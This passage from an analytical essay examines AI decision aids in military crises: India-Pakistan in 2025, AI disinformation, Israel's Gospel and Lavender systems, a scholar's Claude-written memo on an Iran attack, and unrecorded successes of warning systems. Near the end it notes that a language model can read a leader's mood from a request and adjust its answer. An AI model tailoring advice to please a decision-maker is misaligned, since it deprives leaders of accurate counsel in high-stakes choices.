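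The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits Indian and Pakistani leaders with containing escalation rather adeptly once the initial violence of such crises was over. It also says that India, which is larger and richer, has a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) also points to diplomacy, mainly by the United States. Under both explanations, an AI advisor would have contributed little.

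AI may have affected feelings more through fake content than through advice. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026) describes a paper in which SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that AI-enabled disinformation distorted perceptions of the fighting and could easily have prolonged it. The claim about prolonging the fighting is counterfactual, and the Stimson Center warns that false information still obscures what happened. Fake content could also affect AI advice, because a planning assistant that reads social media might pass a fabricated video of dead soldiers to a minister as intelligence, much as the London station passed on newspaper stories.

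Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, notes that AI does not run nuclear launch systems in India or Pakistan. She worries that its spread through their conventional forces could leave less time for decisions and change each side's view of who has the advantage. If she is right, leaders in either country could feel the effects of AI as time pressure even if they never read its advice.

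Other wars show the same division of labor. Israel's Gospel system processes battlefield data to recommend tactical steps, and Ukraine has used AI for intelligence analysis and reconnaissance, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025). Chatham House cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had a high error rate and that operators lacked the time to check its recommendations. These reports are relevant to how carefully people review machine advice under pressure, but the operators were choosing targets in a war already under way.

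In the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning, but there is no public record of whether Donald Trump or his closest advisers consulted a model before deciding to attack. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict at Tufts University, describes trying to find out what a model might have told them. He asked Anthropic's Claude to use only material published by February 26, 2026, and write a memo from the national security adviser on the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader.

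The memo put the chance of a rapid Iranian collapse at 10 to 15 percent, of a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 percent, and of a stalemate that strengthened hardliners at 35 to 45 percent. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting went. It warned of "severe and in several dimensions irreversible strategic costs" and urged the president to weigh alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

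This is a fair example of advice that could calm a leader, but de Waal's prompt asked for scenarios and risks, and specifically for how Iran might retaliate. A president who asked how to punish Iran would have given the AI a different task. De Waal also wrote the prompt after the attack. He checked that every source the memo cited predated the attack, but later events could still have influenced the memo. He acknowledges that he does not know what advice Trump received or whether Trump listened to it.

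### The cases that leave no record

Investigators examine dramatic failures and narrow escapes but not ordinary successes. Sorting the warning and identification cases by whether the machine was right shows this gap.

| | People accepted the output | People rejected or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | Patriot, 2003 | False alarms of 1979 and 1983 |
| Machine right | No famous case | Vincennes, 1988 |

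Cases in which a decision aid worked and nobody escalated are probably the most common, but they tend to go unrecorded. When a display correctly shows an airliner and the crew lets it pass, nobody opens an inquiry. Likewise, if an angry minister once took a decision aid's advice to wait until morning and the crisis then faded, perhaps nobody outside the room knows. Counting the known cases therefore can't show whether decision aids do more harm than good.

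Most of these cases also involve fear. Soviet leaders felt insulted as well as threatened in 1983, and Indian voters were furious in 2025, but there is no public record of a decision aid advising a leader who wanted revenge. According to the theory, accurate information should help least in that situation.

The KGB's model gave the same score whoever asked for it, and the officers in London had to guess from Moscow's telegrams what their superiors hoped to read. A language model can detect a leader's mood from the request itself and adjust its answer within seconds. The United States took 25 years to release the advisory board's review, and nobody has published the Politburo's reactions to its monthly score. An AI system can keep a complete transcript, and if governments preserve it, historians of the next crisis may be able to read what a leader typed, how the system replied, and what she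 ordered an hour later.
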